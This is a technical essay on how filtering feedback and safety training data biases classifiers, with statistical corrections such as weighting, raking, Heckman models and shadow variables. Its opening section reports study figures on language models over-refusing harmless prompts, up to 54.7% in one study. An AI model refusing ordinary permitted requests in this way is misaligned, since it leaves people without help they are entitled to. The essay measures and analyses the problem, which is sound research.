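Even a very small number of harmless training examples can change how often a model refuses. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained without such examples refused up to 54.7% of harmless test prompts. Adding 100 of them substantially reduced these refusals, but attack success rates rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

In all these results, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Extra safe examples might therefore only move the boundary, as in the one-dimensional example. Data from López-Ávila and colleagues can help distinguish a moved boundary from a sharper one. They built pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and one harmless, and added about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to the training data. They then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

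Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16% (about 507 prompts to 64), while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72% (about 1,414 to 1,350). The log-odds of refusal fell by 2.4 for harmless prompts and by 0.5 for harmful ones, whereas a shift in the refusal boundary alone should have lowered both by roughly the same amount. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model better distinguishing harmless prompts from harmful ones. The result covers one topic and one main model, and refusals were identified by a classifier.

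These researchers added missing examples rather than filtering a complete dataset. Their results are good evidence that a shortage of harmless examples near the boundary causes over-refusal, but they do not show how often filtering causes the shortage. Developers may never have collected such examples.

### Filters and dialect

A filter can also remove a disproportionate share of the harmless examples written by one group of people. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use, in the web text that developers use for initial training. One such collection, C4, exists in versions with and without a block list that removes any page containing certain words. By the researchers' counts, the block list removed about 8% of all documents but about 37% of those that an automatic classifier had identified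 as African American Language.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language texts lower average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

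Part of the gap may come from the classifier that identified the dialect. Three speakers of African American Language checked texts from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of those the classifier had rated at least 80% likely to contain it. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or artists' names. The test of the 16 filters used the same 80% cut-off, so some of the low-scoring texts may have been junk that a quality filter should remove. The block list also removed many texts that the speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyping, as its designers intended.

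These filters act on raw text, but similar losses would bias a safety classifier. Suppose a developer took harmless examples from C4 after the block list was applied and harmful ones from an unfiltered source. If the block list removed text evenly across harm scores, the boundary in the one-dimensional example would move 0.23 towards strictness for African American Language, compared with 0.04 for text in general. A classifier that could recognise the dialect would learn to block more of it, and using that classifier to filter the next dataset would pass the error on.

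### Removing the worst content

Developers often have to remove the most extreme material to comply with laws and with rules that protect raters. In the one-dimensional example, this does little damage if the classifier has the right form. Suppose the developer deletes every message with x above 2, where at least 98% of raters would call a message unsafe. The filter doesn't depend on the label, so the odds at every remaining score are still correct. The fitted curve continues to rise beyond 2, so the classifier blocks the worst messages even though none were in its training data.

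A neural network does not have to follow that curve. Its output above x = 2 depends on how it generalises, and the retained data contains nothing to check it against. The worst content may also differ in kind from milder content. For example, a classifier trained on other malicious images may not have learned the features that identify images of child abuse. The developer needs other evidence that the classifier blocks these images, such as a test by an organisation with legal access to the material.

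Experiments on pretraining, a model's initial training on raw text, suggest that removing harmful content can leave a model less able to handle it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained 1.7-billion-parameter language models on different versions of it. Training on only the safest text raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%, measured after further training on harmless data. The rate fell when they added conversations that a language model had written from the most unsafe text, in which an assistant refuses harmful requests.

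The full method reduced the figure to 8.4%. The refusals account for only part of that reduction, because the method also included rewriting harmful text to explain its dangers and attaching warning tags to unsafe passages. The comparison with labelled feedback is loose, since raw web text has no safe and unsafe verdicts for a filter to unbalance. But the experiment suggests that a developer could spare raters without dropping the subject entirely by replacing disturbing material with a rewritten version that still shows the model what to refuse.

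### Limits inferred only from safe behaviour

Some methods learn a limit without any unsafe examples. Inverse constraint learning, used mainly in robotics, starts with demonstrations by an expert who pursues a goal while obeying an unstated rule. The algorithm looks for behaviour that would have served the goal better but that the expert avoided, and infers that the rule forbids it. Because all the data is safe, the retention probability for failures is zero, which violates the positivity assumption that weighting relies on.

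*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method generally recovers the set of states from which breaking the expert's rule is inevitable, rather than the rule itself. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube.

A car approaching a wall illustrates the difference. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. The rule is "do not hit the wall", but a careful driver never goes that fast within 25 metres of it, so the demonstrations contain no examples of this, just as they contain no collisions. If the brakes were half as strong, the region without examples at that speed would extend to 50 metres, although the wall and the rule would be the same.

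In the first of the proof's two steps, Qadri and colleagues show that an expert who avoids only the failures and an expert who avoids the whole doomed region have the same best strategies. Entering the region always leads to a failure, so an expert who never fails never enters it. The region also contains the failures, so an expert who stays out of it never fails. Therefore, no one can tell from safe demonstrations which rule the expert was following.

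They then consider an algorithm that compares the expert with a learner who has the same goal but no rule to obey. The best classifier for telling their states apart gives each state the score

ln(how often the learner visits it / how often the expert visits it)

The proof assumes that the learner and the expert act randomly enough that the learner visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the doomed region. Because the expert never enters that region, the score is infinite there and finite everywhere else, so the inferred limit matches the region exactly.

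Real demonstrations do not cover every safe state. Qadri and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, using demonstrations from about 200 pairs of start and destination. One version could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. The inferred limits roughly matched the doomed regions the researchers had calculated separately, and the less agile car's limit was larger. The researchers attribute the mismatches to parts of the space with few demonstrations. From the data, the algorithm cannot distinguish places the expert avoided because they were dangerous from places the expert had no reason to visit.

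A limit learned from one system may therefore be wrong for another. An agile car held to a clumsy car's limit will avoid places where it could drive safely. If the demonstrations come from a car agile enough to avoid the obstacle at the last moment, the region where a crash is unavoidable is almost the same as the obstacle, and the limit transfers well. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities and forbidding only the states that all the inferred limits exclude.

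Training a chatbot only on conversations that passed a safety review would create a similar ambiguity. A subject might be missing because the reviewers prohibited it, because no user raised it, or because the older model that produced the conversations could not discuss it without mistakes. A more capable model might handle the subject safely, but the approved conversations would not show that it was allowed to.

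## When reweighting recovers the intended distribution

A filter that keeps some kinds of record more often than others distorts a dataset's proportions. An analyst can sometimes restore the original proportions by giving more weight to the kinds that the filter kept less often, as survey statisticians routinely do. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, give the example of a sample that is 70% female when the population of interest is 50% female. To represent that population, each man's answer has to count for more than each woman's.

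The same arithmetic works for feedback data. Suppose a developer wants equal shares of messages about medicines and weapons, and collects 1,000 on each topic. Raters label 20% of the medicine messages and 60% of the weapons messages as harmful. A filter then keeps 90% of the medicine messages and 30% of the weapons messages, without regard to the labels.

| Topic | Collected | Harmful | Kept | Harmful among kept |
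|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1,000 | 200 | 900 | 180 |
| Weapons | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 180 |
| Both | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 1,200 | 360 (30%) |

Inverse probability weighting weights each retained record by one over its retention probability. A medicine message counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times and a weapons message counts 1/0.3 = 3.33 times. The 180 harmful medicine messages then represent 200, and the 180 harmful weapons messages represent 600. That gives 800 harmful messages out of 2,000, or 40%, which is the correct harm rate.

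Horvitz and Thompson introduced this estimator in 1952. It divides the weighted total by the size of the population, here the 2,000 messages collected, while the Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights. The two can differ because a filter that keeps 30% of messages on average may keep a few more or fewer. If it kept 330 weapons messages, 198 of them harmful, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would be 43% and the Hájek estimate 41%. The Hájek estimator also doesn't require knowing how many messages the developer collected. Someone who knew only that medicine messages were three times as likely as weapons messages to survive the filter could give medicine messages a weight of 1 and weapons messages a weight of 3, and get the same Hájek estimate.

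### Why the weights work

Let X be the features an analyst can observe, such as the topic, and let Y be the label. K is 1 if the filter keeps a record and 0 if it discards it, and π(X) is the retention probability. Assume that, among records with the same X, retention does not depend on Y. Assume also that π(X) is above zero for every X in the intended distribution (positivity) and that the analyst knows π(X). Then for any quantity g that depends on the features and the label,

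E[K·g / π(X)] = E[P(K = 1 given X and Y)·g / π(X)] = E[π(X)·g / π(X)] = E[g]

The first step averages over whether the filter keeps a record, given its features and label. The second replaces the probability of keeping it with π(X), which is correct because retention does not depend on the label given the features. The π(X) terms then cancel, because positivity guarantees that none of them is zero.

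If g is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one, the result is the harm rate. If g is a model's training loss, then on average the weighted loss on the retained data equals the loss on the unfiltered data. The proof requires knowing π(X) but uses no features of the discarded records, so it holds even when a release omits those records entirely.

As Ge and colleagues showed, a sufficiently flexible model does not need weights when the filter depends only on the topic. Weights matter more for simpler models and for averages across topics, including test scores. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which training with survey weights made little difference on an unweighted test but improved results on a weighted one. It recommends weighting the test first if a researcher can make only one change. A developer who weights the training data but tests on unweighted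 data from the same filter could easily conclude that the weights had no effect.

### Weights from known proportions

An analyst who doesn't know the retention probabilities may still know what the proportions should have been. Post-stratification divides the records into cells and gives each record the weight

intended share of its cell / retained share of its cell

Medicine and weapons messages should each make up 50% of the data. Medicine messages make up 75%, so each gets a weight of 0.67, and weapons messages make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 2. The weights again have a ratio of three to one because a cell's retained share equals its intended share times π/f, where f is the overall retained fraction. The post-stratification weight is therefore f/π, which is the inverse probability weight multiplied by the constant f. The proof also applies here, under the same assumption that retention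 within a cell does not depend on the label.

Often the analyst knows the proportions for each feature separately but not for their combinations. Raking handles this by adjusting the weights to match one feature's totals, then the next feature's, and repeating until all of them match. Suppose the developer collected 500 messages in English and 500 in Spanish on each of two topics, and the filter removed Spanish messages about weapons at the highest rate. The analyst knows only that each topic and each language should make up half the data.

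| Group | Retained | After raking | Intended, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, English | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Medicines, Spanish | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Weapons, English | 250 | 400 | 300 |
| Weapons, Spanish | 50 | 200 | 300 |

Correcting the topic totals leaves 833 English messages and 367 Spanish ones. Correcting the language totals then leaves 676 messages about medicine and 524 about weapons, so raking has to alternate between the two corrections several times before the topic and language totals all reach 600. Even then, each of the four combinations of topic and language is off by 100 messages. Raking would have recovered all four counts if each retention probability had been a factor for the topic multiplied by a factor for the language.

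Wrong group sizes do no harm if the outcome is the sum of a topic effect and a language effect, because the errors then cancel. Data on people comparing chatbots suggest outcomes can depart from this pattern, though not by much. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) examines how often Americans in different demographic groups declared a tie. For combinations of age and ethnicity, 41% of the variation in tie rates came from interactions, meaning departures from a sum of separate effects. The largest departure across all pairs of traits was 2 percentage points. Even if raking left 10% of the total weight in the wrong groups, the overall tie rate would be off by at most 0.4 points.

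Post-stratification is more exact than raking when full information about the cells is available. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million fictitious Korean profiles with official population statistics by sex, age and province. Before weighting, the share of at least one group defined by these traits was off by 1.81 percentage points. After raking, no group's share was off by more than 0.73 points. Post-stratification removed the error entirely, which was possible because none of the 204 cells (combinations of sex, age and province) was empty.

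### Why the retained data cannot supply the weights

Both methods need a number from outside the retained data, either a retention probability or an intended share. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows why with an example. Suppose a safety classifier scores messages from 0 to 1, and a developer wants the cutoff that 90% of messages fall below. The developer has only a filtered sample, in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without correcting for the filter, the developer would set the cutoff at 0.9.

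A cutoff of 0.9 flags 10% of messages if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the population and the filter removed nothing. But suppose high scores are more common in the population, with a density of 0.1 + 1.8s at score s, and the filter keeps a message with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.8s). The density times the retention probability is 0.1 at every score, so the retained scores are also spread evenly. In this population, 81.9% of messages fall below 0.9, so the classifier would flag 18.1% instead of 10%.

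The two retained samples have the same distribution, so an analyst cannot use them to tell the populations apart, however many records there are. Positivity holds, because even the highest-scoring messages have about a 5% chance of surviving the filter. If the developer published the retention probabilities, an analyst could weight each score s by 0.1 + 1.8s and get 81.9%.

Publishing only the retained fraction (10% in the second case) would not be enough, because a filter that deleted 90% of messages at random from the evenly spread population would give the same f and the same retained scores.

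The same gap appears if an analyst tries to estimate the retention probabilities by fitting a model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples*, write out the log-likelihood, the quantity that such a fit maximises:

Σ over kept records of ln(π / (1 − π)) + Σ over all records of ln(1 − π)

The second sum includes the discarded records, so nobody can compute it from the kept records alone. The proposed remedy is to estimate it from a separate sample of the population.

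### Weights from a reference sample

A reference sample is a set of records that represents the intended distribution and did not pass through the filter. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) uses one that contains people's features but not their answers to the question of interest. For a safety dataset, the equivalent would be a random sample of unlabelled incoming messages.

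One way to use it is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) sets out the steps: pool the samples, mark each record with the sample it came from, and train a model to predict the mark from the features. If η is the predicted probability that a record came from the reference sample, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, give the weight as

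(number of retained records / number of reference records) × η / (1 − η)

Suppose the reference sample has 1,200 messages, half on each topic. Together the two samples contain 1,500 medicine messages, 600 of them from the reference sample, so η is 0.4 and the weight is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. They contain 900 weapons messages, 600 of them from the reference sample, so η is two thirds and the weight is 2. These match the post-stratification weights, but a classifier can more easily handle many features at once, including ones that do not divide neatly into cells.

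The classifier has to capture how the features combine. A model with separate effects for topic and language but no interaction between them would miss the filter's harsher treatment of Spanish messages about weapons. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting*, address this problem with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and can find such interactions without the analyst specifying them. In their simulations, it outperformed a standard logistic model, especially when participation depended on the features in complicated ways. If the reference sample overrepresents some groups, the weights must correct for that as well.

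Analysts can also combine weights with a model m that predicts the label from the features. The combined estimate is

average prediction over the population + weighted average of the prediction errors on the retained data

A reference sample can stand in for the population here, since the predictions require only features. This estimator is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it gives the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are right. Suppose an analyst wrongly assumes that every message had the same 60% chance of surviving the filter but correctly predicts harm rates of 20% and 60% for the two topics. The average prediction is 40%, and the errors average to zero within each topic, so the estimate stays at 40%. If the analyst instead predicts 30% for every message but uses the right weights, the weighted errors raise the estimate from 30% to 40%.

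### Dropping disputed items

In a more difficult case, the developer instead deletes every weapons message on which raters disagreed, 700 in all. By majority vote, 360 of these were harmful and 340 harmless. Of the 300 that remain, 240 are harmful and 60 harmless. The filter on medicine messages is the same as before.

The weights are unchanged because each topic still has the same number of retained messages. The weighted harm rate is now (200 + 800) / 2,000 = 50%. The true rate is still 40%, and the unweighted rate in the retained data is 35%, so weighting has turned an estimate 5 points too low into one 10 points too high. The shortage of weapons messages had masked part of the error in their labels. Weighting corrected the shortage but gave the distorted labels more influence.

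The doubly robust estimate is also 50%. A model trained on the retained data learns that 80% of weapons messages are harmful, because 80% of the retained ones are. Its predictions rely on the same assumption as the weights, so using both doesn't protect the estimate if that assumption fails.

The method still fails when disagreement is recorded as a feature. Among messages with the same topic and the same level of agreement, retention no longer depends on the label, so the first assumption in the proof holds. But disputed weapons messages had no chance of being retained, so positivity fails.

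### Records with no chance of survival

When π is zero, the inverse probability weight is 1/0, which is undefined. Substituting a large finite weight wouldn't help, because there are no records to apply it to. If the filter had deleted every weapons message, the harm rate in the retained data would be 20% under any set of weights. Likewise, no weighting of Anthropic's remaining comparisons can recover the ties that Bai and colleagues excluded.

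Survey analysts often deal with an empty cell by merging it with a neighbouring one. For example, an analyst with no messages about explosives might merge that category with firearms and give the firearms messages more weight. The resulting estimate assumes that the missing messages would have had the same labels as the firearms messages.

The more features an analyst uses for reweighting, the harder it is to find a surviving counterpart for every kind of filtered message. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in causal inference, where treated and untreated people need to be comparable. Adding features makes it more plausible that nothing unobserved drives the selection, but less likely that every combination of features appears in both groups. Text has a very large number of features. Weighting by topic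 alone may miss what the filter responded to, while weighting by detailed wording may leave many kinds of message without a surviving counterpart.

### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting has a price even when all the assumptions hold. Suppose the filter keeps 90% of medicine messages and 10% of weapons messages. The retained data then has 900 records with a weight of 1 and 100 with a weight of 9. The 100 weapons messages determine half of the estimate, so chance variation among them matters a great deal. Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

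effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,800 and their squares to 9,000, so the effective sample size is 1,800² / 9,000 = 360. The 1,000 weighted records give about the same precision as 360 records with equal weights. For a harm rate near 40%, this raises the standard error from about 1.5 percentage points to 2.6. In the earlier example, with weights of 1 and 3, the 1,200 records have an effective sample size of 900.

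Whether weighting improves the estimate depends on how much the harm rate differs between topics. With harm rates of 20% and 60%, the unweighted estimate is 24% instead of 40%, so weighting is clearly better. If the rates differed by only 2 points, the unweighted estimate would be off by 0.8 points, and weighting would probably make the estimate less accurate.

Very low retention probabilities are almost as damaging as zero. If one weapons message in 1,000 survives filtering along with 900 medicine messages, the assumptions hold and the weighted estimate is right on average. But the effective sample size of the 901 records is only 4, and half of the estimate depends on whether the one weapons message is harmful.

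When a classifier is used to estimate the weights, a small error in a probability near 1 can also cause a very large error in the weight. With samples of equal size, a 99% probability that an example came from the reference sample implies a weight of 99, while a probability of 99.9% implies a weight of 999. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves that barely overlap. If their centres are eight standard deviations apart, only about one draw in 30,000 from either curve falls on the other's side of the midpoint. The classifier needs such draws to estimate the weights, so estimating them is nearly impossible without an enormous amount of data.

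Several methods prevent extreme weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses a modified ratio that cannot exceed a chosen limit. Using that ratio directly as a weight would give a steadier estimate but would undercorrect the records that most need correction. Laghuvarapu and colleagues cap the weights and choose them so that the weighted records match the reference sample's average features. Another version of their method also excludes parts of the reference sample with no close counterpart in the retained data. For chemistry data, their approach more than halved the gap between the stated and actual reliability of a model's predictions, compared with existing methods. But after the exclusion, the estimate no longer describes the whole reference sample. On feedback data, the excluded part would probably include the topics that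 the filter thinned out most.

### A reference sample for preference data

A developer would have to draw a preference dataset's reference sample at random before applying the first filter. A sample taken after rater screening could help correct for later deletions of comparisons, but not for the screening itself. *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights* (2021) states that the biased sample and the reference sample must both include every feature related to selection, or a good substitute for it. For preference data, these features could include the prompt, both answers, the models that wrote them, the rater's identity and the time taken.

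If the filter used only such features, the reference sample would not need any verdicts. A developer could set aside the features of a random 2% of records before filtering and publish them with the retained data. This would take almost no extra work, although privacy rules might limit what the developer could release.

Filters on ties or agreement depend on the verdicts, so a reference sample without verdicts is not enough to correct for them. The sample would need judgements from all the raters, including those who were undecided or disagreed. As *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) points out for surveys, a reference sample that records the outcome lets an analyst estimate the population's answer directly from it. With 1,000 unfiltered verdicts, a developer could estimate an overall preference to within about 3 percentage points. That estimate is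 a useful check on the filtered data, but reward models usually train on far more than 1,000 comparisons.

An outsider could use prompts from another source as a reference, but the weights would then reproduce that source's mix of users and topics. Even with official statistics, the choice of reference affects the result. Song and Hong found that, for the same million Korean profiles, the largest possible error in a group's share ranged from 0.56 to 2.22 percentage points, depending on the date of the statistics and which people were counted in them. Chatbot use probably changes faster than a country's population, so prompts collected in 2026 could be a poor guide to what a developer intended in 2022.

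### Matching the raters to the population

Developers usually know more about their raters than about the data they discarded, so demographic weighting is a tempting alternative. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested it in a simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. The simulated population had equal numbers of two types of people, one more likely to call a tweet offensive. The unbalanced dataset had six labels per tweet from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type. Post-stratification gives these labels weights of 0.75 and 1.5, a ratio of one to two, so the researchers duplicated every label from the more sensitive type.

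A classifier trained on the corrected data predicted the share of people who would call a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced set of raters. Without the correction, the classifier's errors grew as the two types of raters became more different. Its accuracy on yes-or-no labels hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction did not help overall, although it showed signs of helping on ambiguous tweets.

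The researchers designed the simulation to satisfy the proof's assumptions. They deleted labels at random within each type, and a person's type was the only systematic reason for disagreement. Eckman and colleagues caution that weighting reduces bias only when the traits used for weighting correlate with the labels, and that it is hard to know which traits do.

Weighting by demographics also does not correct for differences within each group. Suppose women would call 40% of conversations unsafe and men 30%, so a balanced population would call 35% unsafe. A rater pool that is 70% female gives 37%, and weighting restores 35%. Now suppose the developer had screened the raters for agreement with its own staff, and the women who passed call 30% unsafe and the men 20%. Weighting these raters gives 25%, because it corrects the balance of men and women but not the 10-point drop that the screening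 caused within each group. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which, for much the same reason, weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias.

Differences within groups are likely to be large for harm ratings. In *PluriHarms*, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. These figures understate how much traits matter to disagreement between raters, because the prompts ranged from harmless to clearly harmful and most of the variation is between prompts. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Giving a language model people's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve its predictions of their ratings, while training it on their past ratings improved the predictions by a relatively large margin.

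A developer could weight by raters' past behaviour or moral values instead. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that both predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do, but are expensive to collect. It still describes demographics as a useful substitute when nothing better is available. Weighting by moral values would also require knowing how common those values are in the population, which a national census does not record.

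A developer who weights raters has to do so before combining their verdicts. Majority labels leave out the minority's votes, which is one reason *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that recruiting a diverse group of raters is not enough. Someone who has only the majority labels cannot reweight the verdicts after learning that the dissenters on a message belonged to an underrepresented group.

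## Methods for filters that depend on the missing judgement

Weights can restore the balance of topics, languages or raters, but they cannot correct for a filter that removes verdicts because of what the verdicts are. The difficulty is clear from the formula for an average:

overall average = f × retained average + (1 − f) × discarded average

*The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of people who did not take part in a 1980 American survey, points out that survey researchers know how many people did not respond but not what those people would have answered. Similarly, suppose a filter keeps 80% of verdicts, and 70% of the kept verdicts favour the cautious answer. The share among all verdicts is 64% if 40% of the discarded ones favour the cautious answer, and 72% if 80% do. To choose between such figures, an analyst needs either extra data or an assumption about how the verdicts and the filter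 are related.

### Modelling the outcome and the filter together

Economists met this problem when they studied wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias as a variable missing from the regression, and showed how to estimate that variable and put it back. The model has two equations, which Toomet and Henningsen (2008) set out in *Sample Selection Models in R*:

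outcome = b·x + e₁

tendency to be kept = c·z + e₂

The filter keeps a record if the tendency is above zero. Here x and z are recorded features, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything unrecorded. The model assumes that e₁ and e₂ follow bell curves with standard deviations σ and 1, and that their correlation is ρ. If ρ is positive, records with unexpectedly high outcomes are more likely to survive, and

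average outcome among kept records = b·x + ρσ·λ(c·z)

The correction term λ is the height of the standard normal curve at c·z divided by the area under the curve to the left of c·z. That area is the retention probability. λ is 0.35 when the filter keeps 80% of records and 0.80 when it keeps 50%. The analyst models which records the filter kept, uses that model to calculate λ for each retained record, and adds λ to the outcome regression as a variable.

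Suppose raters score answers for helpfulness, and reviewers delete scores that look implausible, low ones more often than high ones. The developer randomly assigns each batch to one of two reviewers. The lenient reviewer keeps 80% of scores, which average 3.675, and the strict one keeps 50%, which average 3.90. Because the assignment was random, the two sets had the same average before review, apart from chance. The gap of 0.225 must therefore come from the difference in λ, which is 0.35 for the lenient reviewer and 0.80 for the strict one. Dividing 0.225 by that difference of 0.45 gives a ρσ of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.35 from the lenient reviewer's average gives 3.5, the average before any deletions.

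This works because the choice of reviewer affects which scores survive but not which scores the raters gave. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. Without a variable that meets it, λ depends on the same features as the outcome, and only its curvature distinguishes it from their ordinary effects. That curvature is slight, since λ stays within about 0.03 of a straight line as the retention probability rises from 50% to 84%. If longer answers were more helpful only up to a point, the regression could show a similar bend without any selection.

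In practice, researchers often use the method without a suitable variable. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There*, reviewed 25 papers from the journal *Criminology* that used Heckman's correction and found potentially valid exclusion restrictions in only four. Without such a restriction, the correction can make estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected. Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair*, surveyed simulation studies and concluded that when λ closely tracks the other variables, ordinary regression on the retained records is the most robust of the simple methods.

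The two-step method is also unsuited to most feedback because it is designed for continuous outcomes. Bushway and colleagues list using it with yes-or-no outcomes as a common error. A related model, the bivariate probit, can handle a choice between A and B, but they note that it cannot be estimated without an exclusion restriction.

Analysts can sometimes detect that the model is wrong. *Sample Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions* (2022) derives patterns that wage data should show if a looser version of Heckman's model holds. The wages of women with no college education were consistent with those patterns, but those of more educated women clearly were not. Passing such a test does not prove the model right, since other models can imply the same patterns.

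### Pattern-mixture models

A pattern-mixture model describes the retained and discarded records separately, then combines them in proportion to their numbers. The earlier filter kept 80% of verdicts for A and 40% of those for B. It retained 640 of 1,000 verdicts, 75% of them for A, so the log-odds of A among retained verdicts are 1.10. If an analyst assumes that the log-odds are 1.79 lower among the discards, they are −0.69, which is a 33% share for A. The combined share is 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33% = 60%, which is correct.

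The analyst cannot estimate the 1.79 from the retained verdicts. It is the logarithm of the odds of keeping a verdict for A (0.8/0.2) divided by the odds of keeping one for B (0.4/0.6). Assuming a difference of 1 would have given an estimate of 67%, and assuming no difference would have given 75%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) describes both pattern-mixture models and Heckman's as methods that rest on strong structural assumptions.

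The pattern-mixture assumption is easier to discuss, though. Someone who worked on the filter may not know how e₁ and e₂ were correlated but may remember whether most of the deleted verdicts favoured B. The analyst can also vary the assumed difference and show how the answer changes. Heckman's model, because it assumes bell curves, can produce a single precise-looking estimate without anyone having considered what the deleted verdicts were like.

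### Shadow variables

A second, imperfect measurement of the missing verdict can replace a guess about it. Suppose the same filter deletes 360 of the 1,000 verdicts but keeps the prompts and answers. An AI judge that was not involved in the filtering compares all 1,000 pairs. Among the retained pairs, the judge picks A on 80% of those where the rater chose A and on 30% of those where the rater chose B.

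The filter responded only to the rater's verdict, so these percentages should also hold for the deleted pairs. The judge picks A on 168 of them, or 46.7%. If a is the share of deleted verdicts that favoured A, then

0.8a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.467

so a is one third. The filter deleted 120 verdicts for A, and adding these to the 480 that survived gives 600 out of 1,000.

The judge's choice is a shadow variable. It must be related to the missing verdict (relevance) but, given that verdict and the other recorded features, unrelated to whether the filter kept the pair (exclusion). In the Heckman example, by contrast, the choice of a strict or lenient reviewer affected retention but was unrelated to the scores. A shadow variable does not have to be accurate. The judge here disagrees with the rater on 20% to 30% of pairs, which does no harm as long as the disagreement rate is the same for retained and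 deleted pairs.

Weak relevance makes the estimate imprecise. With 360 deleted pairs, the standard error of the judge's 46.7% is about 2.6 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for *a*. If the judge picked A on 55% of the pairs where the rater picked A and on 45% of the others, the standard error for *a* would be about 26 points. Bücker (2026) simulated this problem in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, using confidence sets that remain valid when relevance is weak. With 8,000 records, 88.5% of the sets gave both upper and lower limits for the filter's dependence on the outcome when the correlation between the shadow variable and the part of the outcome it tracks was 0.5, compared with 6.8% when the correlation was 0.05.

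The shadow variable also needs enough distinct values. A judge that answers only A or B cannot separate three verdicts (A, B and tie), because many mixtures of the three would produce the same split in the judge's answers. For a continuous outcome such as a harm score, *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) states that at least one shadow variable must also be continuous. The requirement is looser for estimating only an average, and *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021) gives conditions under which the average can be recovered even though the full distribution cannot.

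A shadow variable cannot correct for a filter that removes every tie, because the analyst needs some retained ties to learn how the judge responds to them. The method therefore requires positivity, as weighting does.

### Later events as shadow variables

Later events in a sequence may provide information about a missing score. In a hospital, for example, a patient's outcome score may go missing because the patient is doing badly, while the next laboratory results are still on file. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, apply this idea to off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. They assume that the chance of recording the score depends on the patient's current condition, the treatment and the score itself, but not on anything that happens later.

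They then fit what they call a bridge function. It assigns a number to each possible next state so that, among records with the same condition, treatment and score, the numbers average to the score. The AI judge example has a simple bridge function: 1.4 when the judge picks A and −0.6 when it picks B. If a rater's choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, then

pairs where the rater chose A: 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1

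pairs where the rater chose B: 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0

The analyst finds the two numbers from the retained pairs and applies them to the deleted pairs, where their average is (168 × 1.4 − 192 × 0.6) / 360, or one third, as before. The analyst does not estimate a retention probability, so there are no extreme weights.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They started with complete rewards and deleted some, removing low rewards more often than high ones. When 20% were missing, the method's estimate was off by 0.05 from the value of 2.94 calculated with complete rewards, while an analysis that ignored the deletions was off by 1.59. When 80% were missing, the value calculated with complete rewards was 2.32 and the errors were 2.66 and 9.44, so the method was still much more accurate than the alternative, but its estimate was more than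 double the correct value.

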